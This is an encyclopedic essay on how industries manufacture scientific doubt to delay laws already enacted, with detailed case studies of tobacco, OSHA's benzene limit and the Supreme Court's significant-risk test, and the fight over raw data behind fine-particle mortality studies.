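# Manufactured uncertainty as a way to delay laws already in force

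## What manufactured uncertainty is and where it can stop a law

Manufactured uncertainty is doubt that interested parties create or exaggerate about a scientific finding in order to prevent or delay action. These parties are usually companies that sell the product in question, their trade associations and their consultants. The best-known case is the campaign American cigarette makers ran from the 1950s on against the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Most writing on the subject covers the years before a law exists, when doubt can keep a bill from passing. But even after a law passes, officials and judges can ask at several points whether the evidence is good enough, before the law has changed what anyone does. Legislatures have recently passed laws on artificial intelligence and then postponed parts of them, which again raises the question of what doubt can do to an enacted law.

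### Where the idea comes from

The most quoted line, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 proposal in the files of Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette company. The proposal was to print text about smoking and health inside cigarette advertisements. It described doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of corporate public relations, names a marketing supervisor as the probable author but calls this an educated guess. The company developed the advertisements for its Kool brand and tested them on focus groups.

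By then the campaign was more than fifteen years old. According to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*, the heads of almost every major US cigarette maker met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and agreed to answer the evidence with public relations. They hired the firm Hill & Knowlton. *Manufacturing Uncertainty* (Michaels and Monforton, 2005) quotes the three points the industry stressed on the firm's advice: nobody had established cause and effect, statistics could not provide the answers, and much more research was needed. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, the companies also created a research committee that offered well-paid work to scientists willing to question the link. A 1972 memorandum from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, which SourceWatch reproduces, called the campaign a "holding strategy"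 of creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it".

David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), generalized from this history. His *Manufactured Uncertainty* (2006) names producers of asbestos, benzene, beryllium, chromium, diesel exhaust, lead and plastics among those who had used the strategy. His starting point, set out in *Doubt Is Their Product* (Scientific American, 2005), is that some uncertainty always exists. Researchers cannot feed people a poison to see which dose causes cancer, so they rely on animal tests and past human exposures, both of which leave gaps. A company that wants delay therefore rarely has to invent anything, because it can argue that nobody should act until a real gap is closed.

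Aspirin is his clearest small example. In 1980 the US Centers for Disease Control warned doctors, on the basis of four studies, that children who took aspirin for flu or chickenpox were more likely to develop Reye's syndrome. The country recorded 555 cases that year, and about one patient in three died. The aspirin industry listed 17 flaws in the studies and asked for better ones. By Michaels and Monforton's account, the industry, with help from the White House budget office, delayed a public education programme by two years and compulsory warning labels by four, all before there was a rule to enforce. The labels became mandatory in 1986, after a consumer group had sued, and the disease has since almost disappeared.

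The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway brought the idea to its widest audience with *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). They followed a handful of American physicists through disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming, and argued that these men kept each controversy alive long after most researchers in the field had agreed. In their account, the physicists were mainly motivated by politics, as Cold War anti-communists who saw regulation as a step towards socialism. So an "interested party" need not be a company protecting its sales. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann objected that Oreskes and Conway treat policy as if it would follow from the science when nobody interferes. His objection matters for enacted laws, which stall for many reasons unrelated to science.

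### A catalogue of tactics

In *The science of spin* (2021), Goldberg and Vandenberg tried to turn the idea into a usable checklist. They compared five cases from their earlier review, *Distract, delay, disrupt* (2019): the tobacco industry; the coal industry, over black lung disease; the sugar industry, over heart disease; Syngenta, which makes the weedkiller atrazine; and the Marshall Institute, a think tank that played down global warming. They started with tobacco, listing and defining each deceptive practice they found in company documents, books, journal articles and journalism. They then went through the other four cases one by one, adding practices and broadening definitions as needed.

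The list contained 28 tactics. Five appeared in every case: attacking the design of studies, recruiting reputable people, misrepresenting data, using hyperbolic or absolute language, and influencing government or laws. Swamping agencies to slow them down and abusing requests for data, which both bear directly on enforcement, each appeared in only two of the five cases.

An attack on study design treats a flaw that barely affects a result as if it invalidated the whole study. Cigarette makers went further and dismissed a whole type of study by claiming that statistics could not provide the answers. Recruiting reputable people lets an industry use their standing to support its case. In April 1954 the tobacco industry issued a booklet quoting 36 scientists who questioned the link between smoking and disease. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the industry sent it to 176,800 doctors.

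A subtler tactic is to define how everyone else must measure the harm. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2001) described research there into an industry-backed standard for epidemiology that would have set the threshold above the risk scientists had found for secondhand smoke. If regulators had adopted it, they would have had to withdraw the conclusion that secondhand smoke was a public health problem, even with no new evidence about smoke. The fourth tactic is to hide who is speaking. Philip Morris set up and paid for a group called The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which campaigned for better science in general and did not present itself as a tobacco organisation.

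For their catalogue, Goldberg and Vandenberg chose cases that other writers had already documented as deception, and they did not compare them with honest scientific disputes. The recurrence of five tactics therefore shows what these campaigns had in common, but it cannot show that the tactics distinguish them from honest disputes. Sincere critics also attack study designs and recruit reputable people. Goldberg and Vandenberg acknowledge that some of the tactics have legitimate uses, that they did not search the literature systematically, and that inferring intent was partly a matter of interpretation. They also call the five shared tactics the most effective, but they infer this from how often the tactics appear and did not measure their effect on any audience or law.

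### From statute to penalty

An enacted law goes through several steps before it binds anyone in practice, and the people at each step need different evidence. The American system of workplace rules is a convenient example because OSHA has faced demands for more proof since it was created.

The first stage is the legislature, which needs a majority to pass a statute and no particular quality of evidence, but whose wording determines how much proof will be needed at every later stage. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 tells the secretary of labor to set limits for toxic substances on the "best available evidence" and "to the extent feasible", and opponents have argued about those phrases ever since. No such standard of proof is neutral. *Practical Values and Uncertainty*, a paper on regulatory science, points out that someone has to decide whether regulating too little or too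 much is the more acceptable error. The legislature can also change the standard later or postpone the duty itself. The US Data Quality Act consists of two short paragraphs in a 712-page spending law, and Congress held no hearings or debate on it. It gave outsiders a formal way to challenge information that federal agencies publish, which put a new burden on those agencies without amending any safety rule.

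Next, an agency turns the statute into a detailed rule. It publishes a proposal, takes and answers comments, and issues a final text, knowing that a court may later review whether the evidence on file supports it. A demand for more proof is most effective at this stage, because the agency has to respond. Consultants may submit a reanalysis of an existing study's data in which the original finding disappears. Michaels and Monforton write that the result is studies that appear equal and opposite, and that this encourages officials to do nothing. Unless the statute sets a deadline, an agency can wait almost indefinitely for the next study. Some laws leave the details to a technical standard written by a committee of experts, often with the regulated companies taking part. If the committee keeps asking for more evidence and the standard is late, companies can say, with some justification, that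 they do not yet know what the law requires.

A final rule becomes law on its effective date. Between publication and that date, and often afterwards, an opponent can ask a court for a stay, an order that suspends the rule while the court decides the challenge. An American court asks whether the challenger is likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and it weighs the harm to others and the public interest. The challenger can show it is likely to win by persuading the judges that the agency probably failed to prove its case, without having to show that the substance is safe. The agency can also stop its own rule by reopening it, which means deciding to reconsider, amend or repeal it. It must then give a reasoned explanation, which can be a claim that the science is less certain than it once seemed.

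The compliance date, from which companies must meet the duty, may come months or years after the effective date. The agency sets it mostly on evidence of how long it takes to order equipment, install it and train people, rather than on how dangerous the substance is. In practice, opponents still use doubt about the danger to argue for an extension, because money spent now might be wasted. It seems unreasonable to make a factory spend on ventilation in March if a review due in September might change the limit. Each extension looks small and leaves the rule formally in force.

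An inspector needs measurements and records showing that a particular employer broke the rule, but does not have to prove again that the dust or solvent causes disease. Opponents can dispute the sampling method or challenge the guidance on what to look for. In 2003, opponents petitioned the US Environmental Protection Agency to stop distributing a 1986 booklet on protecting car mechanics from asbestos, arguing that it gave the false impression that brake work was hazardous. The agency removed the booklet from its website and promised a revised version. Michaels and Monforton found that the agency had not issued the revision more than a year after the petition.

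At the penalty stage, an employer who contests an OSHA citation gets a hearing before an independent commission, where the government must prove that the rule applied, that the employer broke it, that workers were exposed and that the employer knew or should have known. If the employer contests in good faith, the period for fixing the hazard does not begin until the commission issues its final order, so contesting a citation can delay the fix at that one workplace. These hearings mostly don't deal with the science of the hazard. The exception is when no specific rule exists and the agency relies on an employer's general duty to keep a workplace safe, because the government must then prove that there was a recognised hazard.

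Doubt about the harm seems to be most effective while an agency is writing or reconsidering a rule, and least effective once inspectors are enforcing it. A company that wants to stop an enacted rule by disputing the science therefore has good reason to take its case to a court, the agency's leadership or the legislature, where a single decision covers every workplace.

### Three different disputes

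Opponents can challenge an enacted rule on scientific, practical or legal grounds. Doubt about the hazard concerns whether the harm is real or how large it is. Doubt about feasibility concerns whether companies can meet the rule with available technology at a bearable cost. A dispute about legal authority concerns whether the statute allows the agency to issue the rule and whether the agency followed the required procedure.

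The plastics industry's response to vinyl chloride in 1974 is a fairly pure example of doubt about a hazard. A company doctor had reported four cases of a very rare liver cancer among workers at one Kentucky plant, other plants then found more, and laboratory animals developed the same cancer at exposures below the legal limit. OSHA proposed a new limit of "no detectable level". The industry's trade association proposed a looser limit and, on Hill & Knowlton's advice, said that nobody had demonstrated a health hazard at that level. If it had argued only that no factory could reach an undetectable level, its objection would have been about feasibility, and more toxicology would have been irrelevant.

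Companies can also raise hazard doubt while admitting that a substance is harmful. When OSHA moved to regulate benzidine, a dye chemical, in 1973, manufacturers accepted that it caused bladder cancer. They argued that the known cases resulted from poor working conditions in the past and that improvements had removed the risk. The disagreement was about how harmful current exposures were, which health data could in principle have settled.

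A practical way to sort these disputes is by what would end them. Another health study might end a dispute about hazard, and a pilot plant might end one about feasibility, but only a court or the legislature can end one about authority. Companies often raise all three in the same brief, and newspapers will report that a court "blocked" a pollution rule whichever argument won. A ruling that the agency exceeded its powers is not evidence that the pollutant is harmless. *Corporate Political Activity* (Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues, 2023), which combines 11 earlier accounts of how the tobacco, alcohol and food industries influence policy, makes a similar distinction. It lists using the law as one strategy and shaping evidence to manufacture doubt as another. The kinds of dispute overlap where a statute makes the agency prove how large a harm is before it may act, because doubt about the hazard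 then becomes a question about authority.

### How historians recognise it

Calling uncertainty "manufactured" requires support, because sincere scientists also ask for more evidence, and critics such as Schachtman, in *Manufacturing Consent*, warn that the label can serve to silence them. To justify the label, historians have mostly relied on three signs.

One sign of manufactured uncertainty is a set of internal documents that contradict what a company says in public. According to the journalist Richard Kluger, a research director at Philip Morris told colleagues in November 1961 that his laboratory had confirmed at least trace amounts of 42 known carcinogens in cigarette smoke, while the industry went on calling the case against cigarettes unproven. In a clearer example from the vinyl chloride files, Hill & Knowlton privately reminded its client that nobody had shown the looser limit to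 be safe either, a point the public statement left out.

Documents like these can show what people knew and what they were trying to do, but not always both. The 1969 Brown & Williamson papers prove an intention to create controversy, but one of the stated objectives is to correct the "false conviction" that smoking causes cancer, so on their face they do not prove that the marketing staff privately believed it did. Documents also surface late and by luck. University of California Press' *The Cigarette Papers* reports that the Brown & Williamson files became public because an anonymous source sent a box of 4,000 pages to a professor in May 1994. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million tobacco documents, and few other industries have left anything comparable. Ongoing disputes will usually have no such papers, and their absence is not evidence of anyone's sincerity or insincerity.

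Undisclosed funding is easier to find. It shows that someone had a motive and wanted to hide it, and it raises the possibility that the sponsor suppressed unwelcome results. Michaels and Monforton complained in 2005 that US agencies had no authority to ask who had paid for the studies they received. But funding does not prove a study wrong, and both sides receive it. In the same article, Michaels and Monforton disclose major support from a fund that a court order had created in litigation over silicone breast implants. A reader who would trust an industry study less because of its sponsor should treat their article the same way, and in both cases the remedy is to check the argument.

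The remaining sign is a standard of proof that rises each time researchers meet it. OSHA's 1973 carcinogen proceedings come close to an example. Manufacturers answered the human evidence on benzidine by saying that conditions had changed. When animal studies implicated dichlorobenzidine, a close chemical relative, they answered that no human case was attributable to it. Upjohn, which had switched from benzidine to dichlorobenzidine in the mid-1960s, blamed benzidine for the bladder cancers at its plant, although nobody had worked with dichlorobenzidine alone for long enough to fall ill. A 1995 study found an eightfold excess of bladder cancer among workers who had started there after benzidine was gone. For another chemical, MOCA, opponents called it "illogical" to rely on animal studies at all, and OSHA ended up with no MOCA standard. Government researchers later screened 385 people at a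 plant that had made MOCA and found three with bladder tumours, two of them non-smokers under 30.

This sign is in the public record, so anyone can check it without a leak. It is also the easiest to misread. Different manufacturers made the arguments about the three chemicals, so the shift from one argument to the next is partly a difference between speakers. A demand for evidence can also rise for good reasons, as when the question changes from whether a substance causes cancer to how much of it does. To prove the charge, someone has to show that a party named the evidence that would satisfy it, that researchers then produced that evidence, and that the same party then asked for something else. Environmental campaigners can also demand too much proof, as Michaels and Monforton admit, when they ask for certainty that a product will do no harm.

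## Benzene at work: the demand to prove a significant risk

Benzene is a colourless liquid that evaporates quickly. American companies produced about 11 billion pounds of it in 1976 and used it in motor fuel, solvents, detergents and pesticides. People who breathe enough of it can develop leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells. When OSHA tightened the workplace limit in 1978, the oil industry disputed how much leukaemia the old limit allowed, though not that benzene could cause it. The new limit did not take effect until almost ten years later. In the meantime, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) turned the dispute over the size of the harm into one over OSHA's legal powers.

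The justices had to reconcile two clauses of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Under the clause on toxic substances, limits must ensure, "to the extent feasible", that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health", even after a working lifetime of exposure. Another clause defines a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". OSHA followed the first and gave the second almost no weight. In 1971 the agency had adopted an existing voluntary limit for benzene, 10 parts per million (ppm) of air averaged over an eight-hour day.

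### The rubber-film workers

In 1974 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which does OSHA's research, saw a "distinct possibility" that benzene caused leukaemia. It did not ask for a change to the 10 ppm limit, because all the known cases had followed very high exposures, such as those of Turkish shoemakers who had worked in air with 150 to 650 ppm. Two years later NIOSH called the proof of a link "conclusive" and asked for the lowest possible limit, although it still had no data on how the risk changed with the dose.

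NIOSH then studied two Ohio plants that made a rubber film called Pliofilm. *Temporal Variation in the Association between Benzene and Leukemia Mortality* describes how workers dissolved natural rubber in benzene and spread it over a conveyor, where the benzene evaporated. In *Leukemia in Benzene Workers* (1977), Infante, Wagoner and colleagues studied people who had worked there in the 1940s and found seven leukaemia deaths among 748 workers, five times the expected 1.4. They failed to trace about a quarter of the group, but a later NIOSH paper with the same title, *Leukemia in benzene workers*, accounted for 98% of the workers and found a similar excess, with seven deaths against 1.25 expected.

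The study's weakness was its exposure figures. The interim report OSHA received in April 1977 gave benzene levels in the plants' air as zero to 15 ppm, which would have meant a fivefold risk close to the legal limit. NIOSH had taken this range from a 1946 state report on one of the plants, which said that new ventilation had brought the air within "safe" limits, then defined as up to 100 ppm. Five of the seven dead had worked at the other plant, in Akron, where state inspectors in 1948 found well over 100 ppm and in places up to 1,000. At OSHA's hearing, NIOSH's witnesses agreed that their study did not prove a fivefold risk at 10 to 15 ppm. OSHA accepted that nobody could tie the deaths to any particular exposure level.

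By then OSHA had already issued an emergency limit of 1 ppm, due to take effect on 21 May 1977, but the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit had blocked it two days before that date. OSHA proposed a permanent rule with the same limit, heard 95 witnesses over 17 days, and issued the final rule in February 1978.

NIOSH had first chosen 1 ppm for vinyl chloride, because simple instruments could not detect much less, and carried it over to benzene. Neither that choice nor OSHA's general policy on carcinogens relied on an estimate of risk. Unless someone had demonstrated a safe level, OSHA assumed that none existed and set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet, so the limit would have been the same whether 10 ppm killed one worker in ten or one in a million.

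### The industry's argument

The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, led the challenge. Its scientific argument was that nobody had measured a leukaemia risk at 10 ppm or below, which was close to true on the evidence available in 1978. The one contrary study, by Dow Chemical, had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 were expected. The three men had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 ppm. But Dow's researchers declined to call this proof, because the men had probably handled other suspect chemicals and nobody in the more heavily exposed group had died of leukaemia.

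An industry witness also estimated how many deaths the stricter limit would prevent, which OSHA had not done. He drew a dose-response curve, which relates the amount of exposure to the chance of disease, and calculated that the limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. He called his material "a lousy set of data" and the result "slightly better than a guess". Taken at face value, his figure works out at about 15 deaths prevented over a 45-year working life, or one worker in 2,000.

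The industry countered with the cost of the rule. OSHA expected companies to spend about $266 million on equipment and roughly another $200 million in the first year, while only 35,000 employees would breathe less benzene as a result. In 1981 the policy magazine Regulation published an estimate by John Morrall and Ivy Broder that the rule would cost $18.9 million for each cancer death averted, compared with $3.5 million for OSHA's acrylonitrile standard. In his Supreme Court dissent, Marshall objected to the cost-per-worker figures because most of the spending would happen once and would also protect everyone hired later. OSHA had found that all 20 affected industries could bear the expense, and the companies did not challenge that finding in court, so the rule was not held up over whether they could afford to comply.

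The gap in the data was real and would have been hard to close. OSHA pointed out that leukaemia could appear anywhere from two to more than 20 years after exposure, and employers had only had to keep to 10 ppm since 1971. Few records existed of what workers had breathed before then. *A case-control study to investigate the association between exposure to benzene* (Rushton and Alderson, 1981) ran into the same difficulty at eight British oil refineries, where the lack of benzene measurements meant that the men had to be sorted by job history. The study found no overall excess of leukaemia deaths. When length of service was taken into account, men with medium or high exposure seemed to be at greater risk than men with low exposure, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. A company could interpret these results as reassuring, while a union could see them as a warning.

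It is hard to call the doubt about benzene from 1977 to 1980 manufactured. The industry gained from it, but its lawyers were right about the air in the Ohio plants, and OSHA had to withdraw its claim that benzene had been shown to cause leukaemia below 25 ppm.

### What the plurality required

The Fifth Circuit struck the rule down in 1978. It accepted that 10 ppm posed some risk and that 1 ppm would pose less, but it found no evidence that the benefit would be "appreciable", as OSHA had claimed. It held that OSHA had to show a reasonable relation between benefits and costs. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits*, many people saw the ruling as a sign that judges meant to join the wider debate over cost-benefit analysis. Environmentalists feared that such analysis would become a pretext for weaker protection.

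The Supreme Court upheld the result by five votes to four, but no opinion had a majority on every point. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. Before tightening a limit, OSHA must therefore find that the workplace is unsafe at the existing one, meaning that it poses a significant risk that a change in practice would reduce. OSHA has the burden of showing that such a risk is more likely than not, but it had required the industry to prove that a safe level existed.

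Stevens gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be a significant risk. If the odds were one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene would be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act. The second risk is a million times greater than the first, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them to draw the line. He wrote that the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA could rely on the best available evidence, make cautious assumptions, and regulate without anything close to scientific certainty.

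He worried about what OSHA's policy would permit for other substances. Researchers had identified thousands of workplace substances as known or suspected carcinogens. If any exposure to any of them justified the lowest feasible limit, OSHA could impose enormous costs for little benefit, no matter how many experts thought the risk trivial. He also noticed that OSHA did not fully follow its own logic. It excused employers from providing medical examinations where exposure was below 0.5 ppm, and it left out some 795,000 petrol station workers entirely.

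The result also depended on two justices whose reasons partly differed from the plurality's. Justice Lewis Powell joined most of the plurality opinion, but he would also have required OSHA to weigh costs against benefits. Justice William Rehnquist thought the toxic-substances clause was unconstitutional where no safe level was known, because Congress had avoided the hard choice and handed it to an agency. The plurality left the question of costs open. The U.S. Supreme Court took it up a year later, in a case about cotton dust, and upheld a standard that OSHA had set without weighing costs against benefits.

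Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the plurality had invented its test. He said the definition it relied on was a stock phrase that Congress had hardly discussed, whereas Congress had paid close attention to the clause about "no employee". His larger objection was that the plurality's approach would put the burden of medical uncertainty "squarely on the shoulders of the American worker".

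He also doubted that the numbers would mean anything. Nobody knew what doses the workers in past studies had received, so any dose-response curve would depend on arbitrary assumptions. If the courts insisted on one, they would either paralyse the agency or force it to "deceive the public" by presenting guesses as knowledge. But since the plurality allowed rough estimates and cautious assumptions, he thought OSHA might be able to issue exactly the same rule again if it reviewed the evidence and declared the risk significant.

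### Estimating a risk that nobody had measured

OSHA met the significant-risk test by extrapolation, estimating the risk at low doses from what had happened to people exposed to high ones.

Much of the evidence came from the rubber-film workers. Researchers used old air samples to estimate how much benzene a person in each department and job had breathed each year. They then added up each worker's years to get a total in ppm-years. Someone who spends 40 years at 10 ppm accumulates 400 ppm-years, as does someone who spends four years at 100 ppm. A short, heavy exposure in the 1940s can therefore be used to estimate the risk of a long, light one under the legal limit, provided that the body responds to the total and not to the peaks. Rinsky and colleagues' *Benzene and leukemia* (1987) matched each worker who had leukaemia with ten who did not and fitted a curve to the difference in their totals.

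The shape of the dose-response curve matters because the curve has to cover doses at which there are few or no cases to count. If the line is straight, a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the extra risk. In the model that Rinsky and colleagues fitted, protection grew exponentially as the limit came down. Marshall had mentioned evidence of the opposite pattern for vinyl chloride, with risk rising steeply at low doses and then levelling off. An agency that assumes the wrong shape can badly misjudge the risk at 1 ppm even if its estimate is right at 100 ppm.

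*More Lessons from Early Warnings* (The Synergist, 2016) reports that OSHA's analysis for the 1987 rule predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at the new limit of 1 ppm. If risk is proportional to exposure, that implies about 100 deaths per 1,000 at the old limit of 10 ppm. Stevens's example of a significant risk was one in a thousand, so the risk at the old limit would have counted as significant even if OSHA had overestimated it many times over. The predicted risk at the new limit was still ten times his example, but the magazine reports that OSHA stopped at 1 ppm because of feasibility.

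OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) gives 10 December 1987 as the date the rule took effect. The main limit was 1 ppm over eight hours, with a ceiling of 5 ppm for short periods, the same as in 1978. OSHA had changed its explanation and added evidence from new animal tests. Its risk estimate was of a kind it had called impossible in 1978, when it said that nobody could construct a reliable dose-response curve. OSHA could produce a usable number, as the plurality had said, but the number depended heavily on assumptions, as Marshall had said it would.

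When a substance has less human evidence against it, the significant-risk test can stop a rule altogether. In 1985 OSHA considered the dust in cottonseed oil mills. According to a Justice Department brief, the medical experts unanimously recommended health surveillance for the workers, partly to collect the evidence needed to judge the risk. OSHA found too little evidence that the dust posed a significant risk that lower limits would reduce. It also had to show a significant risk for later limits, including the one for silica.

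### What the delay cost

Nicholson and Landrigan's *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* (1989) tried to estimate the deaths caused by the delay between the two rules. It combined the number of workers exposed to benzene in seven occupational groups, 238,000 in all, with dose-response data from three epidemiological studies. Most of these workers already breathed less than 1 ppm, about 9,600 breathed between 1 and 10 ppm, and another 370 breathed more than 10 ppm.

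The three studies implied 44 to 152 extra leukaemia deaths from 45 years of exposure at 10 ppm, presumably per 1,000 workers. Nicholson and Landrigan scaled these figures down in proportion for lower and shorter exposures. They concluded that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause 30 to 490 leukaemia deaths, and they expected aplastic anaemia and lymphoma to cause more deaths.

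The top of that range is 16 times the bottom, but the risk figures differ by a factor of only three and a half, so disagreement among the three studies cannot explain all of the spread. The low end also depends on the straight-line assumption, because most of the people counted were exposed to less than 10 ppm. The deaths are calculated, and nobody can identify the workers who would have lived, because leukaemia caused by benzene looks like any other leukaemia. Still, even 30 deaths is a serious harm from a delay that ended with the same limit.

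Nicholson and Landrigan concluded that courts should accept strong evidence of a health risk even when it is incomplete. But the litigation explains only part of the delay. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1980, OSHA took seven more years to issue a rule with the missing finding. Meanwhile, the scientific case had grown stronger. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classed benzene as a human carcinogen in 1982, as *Epidemiological science and cancer control* notes. In a 1986 case brought by the steelworkers' union, the D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, began by calling it "undisputed that benzene poses significant health risks". OSHA could also have avoided part of the delay by including a rough estimate in the 1978 rule, though it could not have known then that the justices would ask for one.

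### The study in China

Later research moved to China, where far more people worked with benzene than in the two Ohio plants. *An expanded cohort study of cancer among benzene-exposed workers in China* compared 74,828 exposed workers with 35,805 unexposed ones in 12 cities from 1972 to 1987. The exposed group had 2.3 times the risk of leukaemia and 3.1 times the risk of acute myelogenous leukaemia. This comparison does not settle what happens at 1 ppm. American and Chinese scientists came closer to answering that when they found signs of blood disorders in workers whose exposure met the American limit, as Michaels reported in Nieman Reports. Outside experts told the trade magazine ISHN that the finding should prompt a review of the limit, while chemical and oil industry groups said they would have to analyse the study first.

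The American Petroleum Institute paid for its own research, raising more than $20 million for a study, according to Michaels. He quotes internal documents in which the study was expected to show that keeping to the current limits does "not create significant risk to workers exposed to benzene". Hazards' *Spin cycle* (2008), also by Michaels, puts the sum at $22 million and says that the companies wanted to counter findings from China backed by the US National Cancer Institute. Those findings could have led to demands for cleaner petrol and tighter control of refinery emissions.

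"Significant risk" is the phrase from the 1980 decision. If a study had found no such risk at 1 ppm, OSHA would have had no legal basis for a lower limit, so the expected result was also the most useful one in court. The sponsor wrote down the conclusion before anyone had the data, which is much better evidence of manufactured uncertainty than anything from the 1970s. It does not prove that the scientists distorted their results. Researchers often tell a funder what they expect to find, and a well-designed study can disappoint the people who paid for it. Michaels's two accounts describe the plan and the money but not the outcome.

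NIOSH has recommended a limit of 0.1 ppm since before the 1987 rule was final. The legal limit is still 1 ppm, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules.

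## Fine particles and diesel exhaust: the demand for the raw data

The oil companies that fought the benzene limit argued that nobody had measured the risk at low doses. In the 1990s, opponents of another American rule wanted the individual health records behind studies that had already found a risk in outdoor air, and a coalition of mine operators fighting a third rule wanted regulators to wait for an unfinished government study of diesel exhaust. Meanwhile, the coalition went to court over that study's data and drafts.

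### The Six Cities study

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are specks less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Many come from burning fuel. Early evidence of long-term harm came from comparing the death rates of whole cities, which could not show whether people in polluted cities died sooner because of the air or because more of them smoked.

*An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (Dockery, Pope and colleagues, 1993) dealt with part of that problem by following individuals. From the mid-1970s, the researchers tracked 8,111 adults in six cities of the Northeast and Midwest for 14 to 16 years. After they adjusted for smoking and other personal risks, the death rate was 26% higher in the dirtiest city (Steubenville, Ohio) than in the cleanest (Portage, Wisconsin), with a confidence interval of 8% to 47%. Deaths from lung cancer and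 from heart and lung disease were higher, but other deaths taken together were not, which is roughly what one would expect if air pollution was the cause.

The study had thousands of participants but only six levels of pollution. Any other difference between the cities that rose or fell with pollution could have produced the same pattern, and Dockery and colleagues conceded that they could not exclude unmeasured factors. A much larger study covered 552,138 adults enrolled by the American Cancer Society. In *Particulate air pollution as a predictor of mortality in a prospective study*, Pope, Thun and colleagues reported in 1995 that mortality was 17% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted.

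The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on these two studies in 1997, when it issued the first national limit for fine particles, an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set such limits at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with a margin of safety, and courts had held since 1980 that the agency may not consider cost. A company that thought the limit too expensive therefore had to show that the science did not support it. Harvard and the Cancer Society held the records behind much of that science.

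### The reanalysis of 2000

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) summarises the critics' objections. Some suspected that the researchers had not fully allowed for smoking, second-hand smoke or lack of exercise. Others pointed out that the pollution measurements covered only one to nine years. Industry representatives and members of Congress pressed for the data, and some insisted that anything produced with federal money should be public. The researchers replied that they had promised the participants confidentiality.

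In April 1997 a Harvard dean asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis. The institute typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from makers of vehicles and engines, so neither side could easily dismiss it as working for the other. It barred anyone connected with the original studies from the panel that supervised the work, but allowed published critics, two of whom served. The panel picked a Canadian team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, from 13 applicants. The team agreed to keep the records on a secure computer system and to return or dispose of its copies afterwards.

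Krewski's team audited a sample of the records and found a few errors, none of which changed the results materially. It then repeated the original calculations and got a ratio of 1.28 for the six cities, against the published 1.26, and 1.18 for the Cancer Society study, against 1.17. Next it tried to make the association disappear by adding variables that the original researchers had collected but not used, such as physical activity, lung function and marital status, but none made a material difference.

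Other tests did weaken the result. In the Six Cities data, the association fell substantially but remained statistically significant once the team accounted for the decline in pollution over the years. In the Cancer Society data, nearby cities resembled each other in both pollution and mortality, so they were not fully independent observations, and correcting for this also reduced the estimate. Adding sulphur dioxide, a gas that often accompanies fine particles, to the analysis reduced it too. The team concluded that more than one component of city air might be responsible for the deaths.

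A sceptic could fairly point out that if sulphur dioxide did part of the damage, cutting particles alone would save fewer lives than the original ratio implied. But the charge that bad records or overlooked habits had produced the whole association did not hold up. *Mortality Risk and Fine Particulate Air Pollution in US Adults* (2019) lists later cohort studies in the United States, Canada, Europe and Asia, and cites a meta-analysis that found in them "compelling evidence" of an increased risk of death.

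The reanalysis took just over three years and does not seem to have delayed the 1997 limit. The EPA named the areas that exceeded the limit only at the end of 2004, after building a network of monitors and defending the rule in court. The reanalysis did not end the demand for the data. In August 2013 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted to subpoena the EPA for data from the same two studies.

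### From a request to a legal requirement

While Krewski's team was at work, Congress wrote the demand for raw data into law. In 1998 Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama added a provision to a spending bill that opened data from federally funded research to requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The White House budget office, which had to work out the details, narrowed the Shelby Amendment considerably. It limited the provision to data behind published findings that an agency had used in an action with the force of law, and it exempted medical files whose release would clearly invade someone's privacy. Much of the Six Cities data fell under that exemption. The amendment also did not cover research that companies had paid for themselves, so a manufacturer could request a university's data while keeping its own private.

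In 2003, opponents of the asbestos booklet for car mechanics used the Data Quality Act of 2000, which required the budget office to write guidelines on the quality and objectivity of government information. Under the guidelines, qualified outsiders should be able to reproduce influential results, but an agency may rely on other rigorous checks when the data must stay private.

Judges have given less help to people seeking data. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the 1997 particle limit in 2002, it rejected the argument that the EPA had to obtain and publish the raw data behind every study it used, because such a requirement would have made much relevant research unavailable to the agency. In 2006 another appeals court ruled against the Salt Institute, a trade association that had invoked the Data Quality Act to get data from a federally funded trial on salt and blood pressure. The court held that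 the act gave the association no legal right to the information.

The EPA's own leadership made the next attempt in 2018, when it proposed to stop relying on important studies unless the underlying data were public. Supporters said this would end "secret science". The final rule, published in January 2021, two weeks before Donald Trump's first term ended, was milder and told officials to give greater consideration to studies whose dose-response data outsiders could check. Even so, an old study could have lost influence because its authors had promised participants confidentiality decades earlier, even if no one had found a fault in it.

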